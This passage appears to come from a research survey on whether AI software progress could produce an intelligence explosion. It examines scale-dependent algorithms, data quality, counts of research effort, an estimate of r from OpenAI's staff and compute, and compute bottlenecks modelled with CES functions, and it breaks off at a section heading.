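Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit grows with scale. Developers changed how they divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that puts most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used a model called Chinchilla to show that training data should grow about as fast as model size. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, but beyond that the Kaplan rule wastes more and more compute.

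At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a leading training run in 2023, the extrapolated curves give a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule. All other changes contribute a further factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the doublings. The earlier estimate is still 6.5× larger, and Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from data, many small inventions or errors in the exponents.

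If this is right, software progress has no single rate. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, where the gain stays at 2×. Small developers have also gained much less than large ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would bring in hardware.

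### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 comes from extending a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the degree of scale-dependence may change with scale.

Small errors in the slope have large effects when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent up or down, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The first version of the paper put the 2012–2023 total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure, and its extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gave more than 20,000×.

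The LSTM may also have had worse settings. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They note that researchers long thought an older optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers, until others found settings that closed most of the gap. Evidence from speech and translation models is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between designs in translation, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

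The growing advantage is therefore well supported within the range of the experiments, where the curves fit closely, but the estimate of its size at the frontier could be ten times too high or too low. The claim that two changes produced most of the gain is more robust, because it held in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

It may even be too cautious, because it treats the benefit of mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), points to two studies in which the benefit grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates disagree, but both are well above 2×.

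### Two models with the same past

Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as

C = A · T

where C is an index of capability, so that A is the residual C/T. In this model, better algorithms can raise capability without limit on fixed compute.

Scale-dependence suggests a different form. In the simplest version, an algorithm can only deliver its full benefit if the training run is large enough:

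C = min(A, T) · T

With compute fixed at T = 10, the two models give the same result until A reaches 10. Beyond that, the second model's result stays at T², which is 100.

| A | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 400 | 100 |

Past data may not show which model is true. Suppose the second model is true and A has stayed at 1,000 for years because nobody has invented anything. Compute grows fourfold a year, from 10 to 40 to 160, so capability rises from 100 to 1,600 to 25,600. An analyst who divides capability by compute gets 10, 40 and 160, and concludes that software improves fourfold a year. If compute then stays at 160, capability will stay at 25,600, but the analyst will expect better software to raise it to 102,400 a year later.

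The min formula is an extreme case, because once A exceeds T, doubling compute quadruples capability and better algorithms add nothing. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show a milder effect. When a Transformer's compute doubles, an LSTM needs 2.6 times its previous compute to match the improvement. But any scale-dependence creates a problem for forecasts that infer the effect of software from the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their own calibration, and warn that scale-dependence would make the two effects differ.

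Tillman uses the first version's figures to show how much this could matter. The 21,400-fold gain along the historical path of compute falls to 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. This cuts the measured progress by about half, from 14.4 doublings to 7.3. Most of the remaining progress comes from the one-time switch to Transformers.

### Would researchers find other algorithms on fixed compute?

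The record comes from years when training compute grew rapidly. A laboratory that expected a much larger training run next year had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well at that size. Economists call this *directed technical change*, in which inventors concentrate on using whatever is becoming cheap or plentiful. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for gains at the existing scale, and might find some that nobody had looked for. A history of scale-dependent inventions would then be a poor guide to what is possible, because it would reflect what laboratories wanted at the time.

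*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, 2026) gives some support for this. It argues that better model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Training becomes unstable and memory runs out as models and clusters grow, and much of the research went into solving these problems. Researchers on fixed hardware could spend that effort on other work.

Anson Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. The argument from incentives only partly answers this, because universities and small companies have always had tight compute budgets and strong reasons to look for such gains. Scale-dependent inventions are also hard to recognise in small experiments, where their benefits may seem small. Cunningham and colleagues say they still have to add directed technical change to their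 models, so the argument from incentives is plausible but not yet quantified.

Tillman adds that scale-dependence might make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a different set of algorithms possible, a laboratory that automates research after a large build-up of hardware may find many algorithms that do not work with today's compute. Past progress would then be of little use in estimating how many there are.

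Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which suggests that progress on nearly fixed compute is possible. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation for the improvement.

### Better data as software progress

The software residual also includes gains from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large fraction of the residual.

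Millidge's clearest example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Their architecture and training setup are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with a great deal of *synthetic data*, which is text generated by AI systems, including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. In Millidge's view, this prepared Qwen3 for the tests from the start of its training. Llama 2 probably retains more obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models as evidence that performance can improve greatly at a fixed size and amount of compute.

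AI laboratories' spending also shows that they value data, though it does not show how much compute the data saves. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as Millidge can tell, from large AI laboratories. This work now includes building *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are copies of websites and computer systems where models practise tasks and receive rewards.

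Anson Ho finds synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case that better data explains the measured software gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But a laboratory needs the teacher first, so this saving does not by itself advance the frontier. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, which makes Ho doubt that data explains everything.

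Millidge acknowledges that he presents no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han ran a similar test. They took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a single dataset would not be a fair comparison between models trained on different datasets.

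Better data gave a 12.0× gain over the period, and better designs gave 3.7×. Measured in doublings, data contributed about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. The gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product, 44×. Moving from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 gave only about 1.57× a year, or 15× in total.

This does not contradict the LSTM result, because each study could detect little of what the other found. The 2019 design was GPT-2, already a Transformer, so the comparison excludes the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed dataset, so their results could not include any gain from better data.

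Patel and Han's result may not carry over to large models. Careful data selection helps a small model greatly because its capacity is limited, while a large model can absorb almost anything useful. Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a diverse collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older web text, probably because the benchmark questions were mostly about ordinary English prose. The study also leaves out synthetic data, expert demonstrations and everything after pre-training.

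### Would data hold back automated researchers?

If much of the progress came from data, automated researchers would have to keep improving the data too. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that they could. He first argues that software progress also lowers the amount of data needed, so a forecast that extends this progress does not assume a growing supply. He adds that researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

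Davidson is more worried about data quality. Until now, laboratories have improved their data largely by drawing on human skill, such as by filtering out bad text or paying experts to record how they work. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create data better than any that exists, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each example. He expects this to be harder but possible, because setting and checking a difficult problem is often easier than solving it.

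He also describes a "paradigm tax". AI systems learn today's research techniques from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, but no such material exists for a technique they have just invented. Because they need far more examples than people do, they may be worse at using their own inventions than at using existing techniques. They can write new material, but that takes time and compute.

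Davidson argues that both obstacles slow every step by about the same proportion, so they do not stop acceleration. In the earlier example with r = 1.3, the first three doublings take 8, 6.5 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9.7 and 7.9 months, and each is still shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays a constant proportion. If it grew by a quarter with every doubling, the same steps would take 12, 12.2 and 12.4 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Creating data beyond the best available might well get harder at each level, and the historical record comes from years when people could still supply better data. Davidson points out that data in many areas has already come close to the level of top experts. He finds it plausible that progress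 in those areas has not slowed, in which case the effect is probably small.

His critics doubt that AI could quickly get far enough to start the process. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience and never write down. The article appeared in the AI publication Transformer before Davidson's essay. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement-learning environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

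Davidson agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if skills learned in one environment transfer poorly to others. He and Reed disagree more sharply about what happens afterwards. Davidson expects automated researchers to find learning algorithms that need as few examples as people do, and to apply them to other work, as the Transformer was extended from text to images and sound. Reed thinks such researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms, and no experiment yet provides direct evidence on this question.

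How easily AI can automate data improvements depends on the kind of data. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements to pre-training data are easy to automate, because the work consists of filtering the text differently, training a small model and checking whether it does better. AI systems could run such tests quickly, although nobody can keep improving a fixed stock of web text forever. Recording what experts know is slower, and McIntyre's complaint applies to that work.

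Davidson is less confident about scale-dependent algorithms. He treats the problem they pose as a shortage of compute rather than data. If software would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r would also halve, from 1.3 to 0.65 in the example. He thinks this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion.

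## Counting research effort and estimating its return

Estimating r requires the growth rate of research effort as well as the rate of software progress. Nobody outside a laboratory can observe research effort directly, and even a laboratory would have to decide how many experiments are worth one researcher. People who estimate r therefore count a proxy, such as scientific papers, employees or dollars.

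Economists have the same trouble with other technologies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate r, quotes Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the cases they had to abandon. One was the price of light, despite its long record. Generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to build a series that captured all the relevant research.

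### Papers and authors

OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, labels papers by topic. Erdil and colleagues use it to count how many different authors have published on a topic. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, count papers instead, so a researcher who publishes more counts for more. For computer vision, both studies use only papers labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". For language models, Ho and Whitfill use only papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

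These counts go back many years and cover many fields, but they leave out compute and people who train models at companies and publish nothing. If companies publish a shrinking share of their work, the counts also grow more slowly than the research does.

The choice of labels can matter just as much. A new field starts with almost no researchers, so a narrow count can grow far faster than a broad one. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and dividing its growth rate by that of the number of authors gives an r of 1.45. This implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year, which is plausible for a field that had barely existed in 2012. If an analyst had instead counted a broader group of researchers that grew by 30 per cent a year, the same software progress would give an r of 3.5.

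Erdil and colleagues find that an analyst often can't choose a count of research effort by testing which one best predicts software progress, because no available count predicts it better than the assumption that research effort has no effect (λ = 0).

Erdil and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. A statistical test could not reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues argue that anyone who believes research raises productivity, as most people do, must have reasons from outside the dataset. They do not claim that research has no effect.

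### Estimates for whole fields

For most kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate covering a decade or so, which is too little to determine the parameters of the growth equation. They therefore used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values, in which r had a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and narrowing it using that single observation.

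| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Neither involves training a neural network. The reinforcement-learning figure covers systems that do, but it measures how much practice data a system needs, not how much compute.

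All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The software figure used for SAT solvers also has the weakest support in the table. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

Except for linear programming, the fitted values are fairly close to the simple ratio of growth rates. This is expected, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which inputs and outputs would typically both grow at a steady exponential rate. The fitted values are therefore more useful for estimating the uncertainty in the ratio than for checking it. The true uncertainty is wider than the ranges given, which assume that the growth equation is right and that the number of authors is a good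 measure of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to paper counts. Their central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its entire 90 per cent range is above 1.

The central values of λ in Erdil and colleagues' four fields range from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio r = λ/β is still usable. It may be, because if effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the data can determine r without determining either exponent. For example, λ = 1.4 with β = 1 and λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 would fit the record equally well, and both give an r of 1.4.

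### An estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort inside a company. They used OpenAI's staff counts and its yearly spending on compute for the period after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If research effort combines the two, its growth rate is a weighted average of theirs, and

r = g_A / (s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L)

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_K that of compute and g_L that of staff. The weight s is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, and the formula assumes that the two elasticities sum to one. The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so a tripling counts as 1.1.

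Ho and Whitfill put g_K at 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, and g_L at 0.85, or 2.3-fold. They set s at 0.67. For software they use 1.1, the familiar threefold gain a year. With these numbers the formula gives

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

On this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and software improved about threefold, so the estimate of r is just below the threshold. The estimate based on counts of language model papers is above it.

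The result depends mostly on the rate of software progress. The table below keeps OpenAI's inputs fixed and changes only that rate. Every value is simple arithmetic on Ho and Whitfill's inputs, not an estimate they endorse.

| Software progress per year | g_A | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 3.5× | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 6× | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The studies of leading models support a range of roughly 3× to 6× a year, so with these inputs r could be from just under 1 to about 1.6. Anson Ho's later guess of 10× raises r to 2.

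There is a good argument for using a rate above 3×. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, but OpenAI's staff and compute also produced the gains from post-training, so dividing the pre-training gains by all of the input underestimates r.

### Why a share of spending can serve as an elasticity

Nobody has directly measured how much more research a laboratory gets from one per cent more compute. Ho and Whitfill infer it from OpenAI's budget by assuming that the company keeps its costs as low as possible, so that an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it is spent on compute or staff. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so one per cent more compute would have cost about $10 million and one per cent more staff $7 million. The extra compute would therefore have produced about 10/7 as much additional research as the extra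 staff. If the two elasticities (the percentage increases in research from one per cent more of each input) sum to one, they are about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for staff, the same as each input's share of spending.

The compute share rises to about 0.75 if we count only research staff, include their equity and use a broader definition of research spending. The 0.67 in the formula is the average of 0.59 and 0.75.

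The argument fails if a company cannot buy as much as it wants at the going price. During a chip shortage, a laboratory might want more compute but find none for sale. An extra dollar of compute would then be worth more than an extra dollar of salary, and compute's share of spending would understate its elasticity. Similarly, if a laboratory hires from a small pool of experts and each offer raises the pay of its existing staff, another researcher costs more than one salary. The salary share then understates how much researchers contribute.

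Timing can also make budget shares a poor measure of how much each input matters. A laboratory may commit to a data centre years before it opens, so this year's compute bill partly reflects an old forecast of this year's needs. Budget shares also omit useful inputs that are free, such as published university papers that OpenAI's researchers learn from.

None of this changes the 0.96 much. A compute share of 0.59 gives 0.99 and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93. If only staff mattered, r would be 1.29, and if only compute mattered, it would be 0.85. The two inputs grew at fairly similar rates, so the weights don't affect their average much. The weights would matter far more if compute stopped growing while AI labour multiplied. Ho and Whitfill warn that the share is a snapshot and may not hold for long.

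### What the company figures leave out

A headcount includes salespeople as well as researchers. If OpenAI hired sales and support staff faster than researchers after ChatGPT became popular, the growth in its total headcount overstates the growth in its research labour, and the estimate of r is too low. A headcount also doesn't measure changes in ability. A laboratory that grows quickly may have to hire less experienced people, or its fame may attract better ones.

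Compute spending has a similar problem. A company's total bill covers customers' requests and final training runs as well as experiments, so experimental compute may grow at a different rate from the total. If serving customers took a growing share of the bill, experimental compute grew more slowly than 3.7-fold a year.

The most serious gap is *research inference compute*, the compute used to run AI systems that do or assist research. No public data series exists for it, and Cunningham and colleagues list its share of research spending among the biggest unknowns in the subject. Leaving out AI labour was probably harmless when AI only suggested the next line of code. If AI labour has since become a large and fast-growing input, an analyst who counts only people and experiments will credit its results to the people and overestimate r.

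The formula also requires converting spending into a quantity of research, since twice the money does not buy twice the research if prices have changed. Bloom and colleagues did this for the US economy by dividing research spending by a measure of researchers' wages, the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues point out that a graduate of 1949 is very different from one of 2015. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu's argument that the correction may be too weak, because an additional researcher may be less productive than the average existing one.

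A proper price index for AI research would need at least the wage of a researcher of constant ability, the price of a constant amount of useful compute, and a price for AI labour, which is the hardest part. A price per word of output is not enough, because a newer model may do with one page of reasoning what an older one could not do with a hundred. No one seems to have built such an index.

Ho and Whitfill avoid the wage problem by using headcount, but they measure compute by spending. If compute became cheaper over the period, the amount used grew faster than spending, so the true r is lower than their estimate. If scarcity made compute more expensive, the true r is higher.

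A few invented but plausible values show how much these gaps could matter. Each row changes one thing in the calculation that gave 0.96.

| Change to the calculation | r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Research staff grew 1.6-fold a year, not 2.3-fold | 1.07 |
| The price of compute fell by 20% a year | 0.85 |
| AI labour has a weight of 20% and grew tenfold a year | 0.80 |
| Outside research has a weight of 50% and grew 1.5-fold a year | 1.41 |

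### Research done elsewhere

The last row concerns *spillovers*, the benefit that one group gets from another group's research. Transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. This idea owes much to work in computer vision, which a count of natural-language papers leaves out. OpenAI's researchers also build on academic papers, so a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the university researchers whose work they use.

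Ho and Whitfill think their estimates of r are probably too low because their index of research effort leaves out academic staff and compute. AI companies have nearly doubled their staff each year, and OpenAI more than doubled its stock of compute in the year before the essay. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort for the same software progress and raise r.

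They also give a reason to doubt the size of the correction. Ideas from outside the large companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether those ideas work at the scale of a frontier model. If so, outside research deserves a small weight. A broader count also includes irrelevant work, since many computer-vision papers do nothing for language models.

Paper counts also have an error in the opposite direction because they ignore compute, which at OpenAI grew faster than staff. If compute grew faster than the number of papers, leaving it out understates the growth of effort and overstates r. The direction of the overall bias is therefore clearer for the OpenAI estimate than for the paper counts, though leaving out AI labour could offset the bias in the OpenAI estimate too.

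A higher r due to spillovers need not make an explosion more likely. In the last row of the table, half of research effort comes from outside and r is 1.41. If AI takes over all the research at one laboratory while outside research stops growing, only half of the total effort rises with A, so the relevant return is half of 1.41, or about 0.71. That is lower than the uncorrected estimate of 0.96. The full 1.41 applies only if AI also does the kind of research that the laboratory used to get from outside.

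### When the ratio of growth rates is right

Dividing one growth rate by another gives r only on what economists call a *balanced growth path*, where effort and efficiency each grow at a constant percentage rate. Off that path, the growth rate of A itself changes at the proportional rate

λ · g_R − β · g_A

If this is positive, progress is still speeding up towards its long-run rate, and the ratio is lower than r. If it is negative, progress is still slowing down, and the ratio is higher.

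Computer chess offers the best test of how large the error can be, because its records are unusually detailed. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, update it frequently and measure the playing strength of the updates. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these measurements into gains in efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of test runs per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program.

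Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.4, which is well above the threshold. Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to the full series, allowing for random noise and sudden jumps, and estimated λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). If their model is right, the simple ratio is almost three times too high.

With the fitted values, 23 per cent annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency gains of only about 19 per cent a year. The observed rate of 55 per cent must then come largely from temporary conditions, such as easy early gains. One large jump came in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network to judge positions.

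In the growth equation, the gap to the long-run rate closes at a speed of λ times the growth rate of effort. With the chess values, closing half of it takes about eight years, so even eleven years of records cover only the approach to balanced growth. OpenAI's inputs grew much faster, at 1.15 a year in logarithms, so with the same λ half of the gap closes in about a year and a half. The ratio is therefore less likely to be badly wrong for language models than it was for chess, but the three years of data are only about twice that long.

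Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their formula requires software to progress at a constant rate, and they think the evidence for this is weak. They suspect that reasoning models may have sped up progress. If so, the ratio understates r.

A recent rise in the growth of inputs would have the same effect. Their figures end in 2025. Suppose r is 1, λ and β are both 0.5, and effort and efficiency have each been growing 2.7-fold a year. A laboratory then buys more chips or puts many more AI systems to work, and effort starts growing 4.5-fold a year. Efficiency at first grows no faster than before, so the ratio of its growth rate to that of effort drops from 1 to 0.67. The ratio recovers to 0.81 after one year and 0.90 after two. An analyst who divided the newest growth rates during that time would report weak returns to research, although they had not changed.

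Mixing periods causes the opposite mistake. If software has improved faster lately because inputs have grown faster, dividing the recent rate of software progress by the input growth of 2022 to 2025 makes r too high. This is a reason to be careful with the value of 2.0 in the earlier table, which combines OpenAI's older inputs with a guess that Anson Ho made in 2026. Nobody has published the later inputs that would match his guess.

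Research effort causes progress, but progress also causes effort, and better statistics cannot fix this problem. People put more effort into research when it seems promising, and AI companies raised much of their money after their models had impressed investors. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in chess and did not find a convincing one, so they cannot say whether their estimate is too high or too low.

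### From the estimates to a best guess

Forethought's 2025 report on the software intelligence explosion puts r at roughly 1 to 4, higher than most of these results. It defines r by cumulative effort, meaning all the research done so far, whereas the growth equation uses the effort at each moment. The two definitions agree in the long run if effort grows exponentially and researchers do not duplicate one another's work. They differ over shorter periods. For example, if a field has the same number of researchers for ten years, its current effort does not grow, but its cumulative effort rises every year.

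The report starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adds a rougher one for algorithms in general. In a study of many kinds of algorithm, the median rate of improvement was 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs in the United States grew 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer-science degrees 20- to 25-fold, which comes to around 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought rightly advises treating this estimate with great caution. Most programmers do not invent algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of how many people were trying to.

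Two adjustments then raise the range. Gains from post-training and from faster-running models multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might raise it by another factor of two. A full count of research output should include these gains, since researchers produced them. But both factors are judgements rather than measurements, and they account for much of the gap between 1.4 and the top of the range.

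The agreement between publications is also weaker evidence than it appears. Forethought took its figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning, chess, SAT solvers and linear programming from Epoch AI's analysis. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a more detailed model of the same scenario, acknowledges that it and Forethought's report draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill reused Erdil and colleagues' method, and Anson Ho worked on both studies. An error in how this small group counts authors or fits the equation would affect almost every cited estimate of r.

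For language models, OpenAI's inputs with software progress of 3× to 6× a year give a return of 0.96 to 1.56, though correcting for missing inputs could move either end by a few tenths. This range seems the most defensible because it uses the inputs of a company that builds frontier models. It includes values above and below the threshold of 1, but it comes from years when compute grew several-fold annually. With hardware fixed, Forethought lowers its own guess to between 0.5 and 2, and Ho and Whitfill's simplest adjustment divides all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

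## Whether compute and time limit what more researchers can do

AI researchers need chips to test new ideas. Suppose a laboratory that can run 100 experiments a week adds a million AI researchers but no chips. The researchers will choose experiments more carefully and write the code faster, but after that most of them can only wait for results. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress then slows even if the number of researchers keeps growing.

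Tom Davidson discusses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and considers it one of the strongest against a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli agrees that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves it out of his model.

### How easily thought replaces experiments

Economists describe such cases with a *CES production function* (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For AI research it is

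R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experimental compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 they work like a recipe with fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra compute add nothing. At σ = 1 the function becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), known as *Cobb–Douglas*, in which more labour always helps, but less than in proportion.

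If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. Davidson calculates this limit as a multiple of today's effort, giving labour and compute equal weight. The table converts his figures to σ, adds a row for σ = 0.7, and repeats the calculation with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute at OpenAI.

| σ | Highest speed, equal weights | Highest speed, compute weight of two-thirds |
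|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 2.6× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 15× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI raised the objection in this form and cited Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson was told that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Given how much a laboratory could do with unlimited thinking, he considers a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. He concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That conclusion depends on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a ceiling of 30× requires a σ of about 0.89.

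Davidson also argues that the exact value of σ in his range makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. The formula only partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour and equal weights, progress is 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83. At 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 316 and 20.

A ceiling on research effort also changes the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for AI that can fully replace human researchers, on fixed hardware. In the notation used here, they are

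| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute and the usual threshold applies. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off near its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think the possibility of an explosion depends almost entirely on σ.

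### What four laboratories bought

To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories responded when compute became cheaper. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. A laboratory that then uses twice as much compute per employee still splits its budget in the same way, which implies σ = 1. If it uses more than twice as much, it is replacing labour with compute, and σ is above 1. The regression is

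ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where H is the number of employees, w the wage and p the price of compute. It assumes that laboratories minimise costs and that AI did no research before 2025.

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The tables list 27 firm-years, although these ranges add up to 25. Each firm has its own baseline, so the estimate comes from changes within firms over time.

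In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments big enough to show what would happen in a leading model. They define this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. The regression for this version adds training compute as a control.

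When they measure raw compute, they estimate σ = 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. When they count near-frontier experiments instead, they estimate σ = −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The table gives their main checks, with standard errors in brackets.

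| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

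### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

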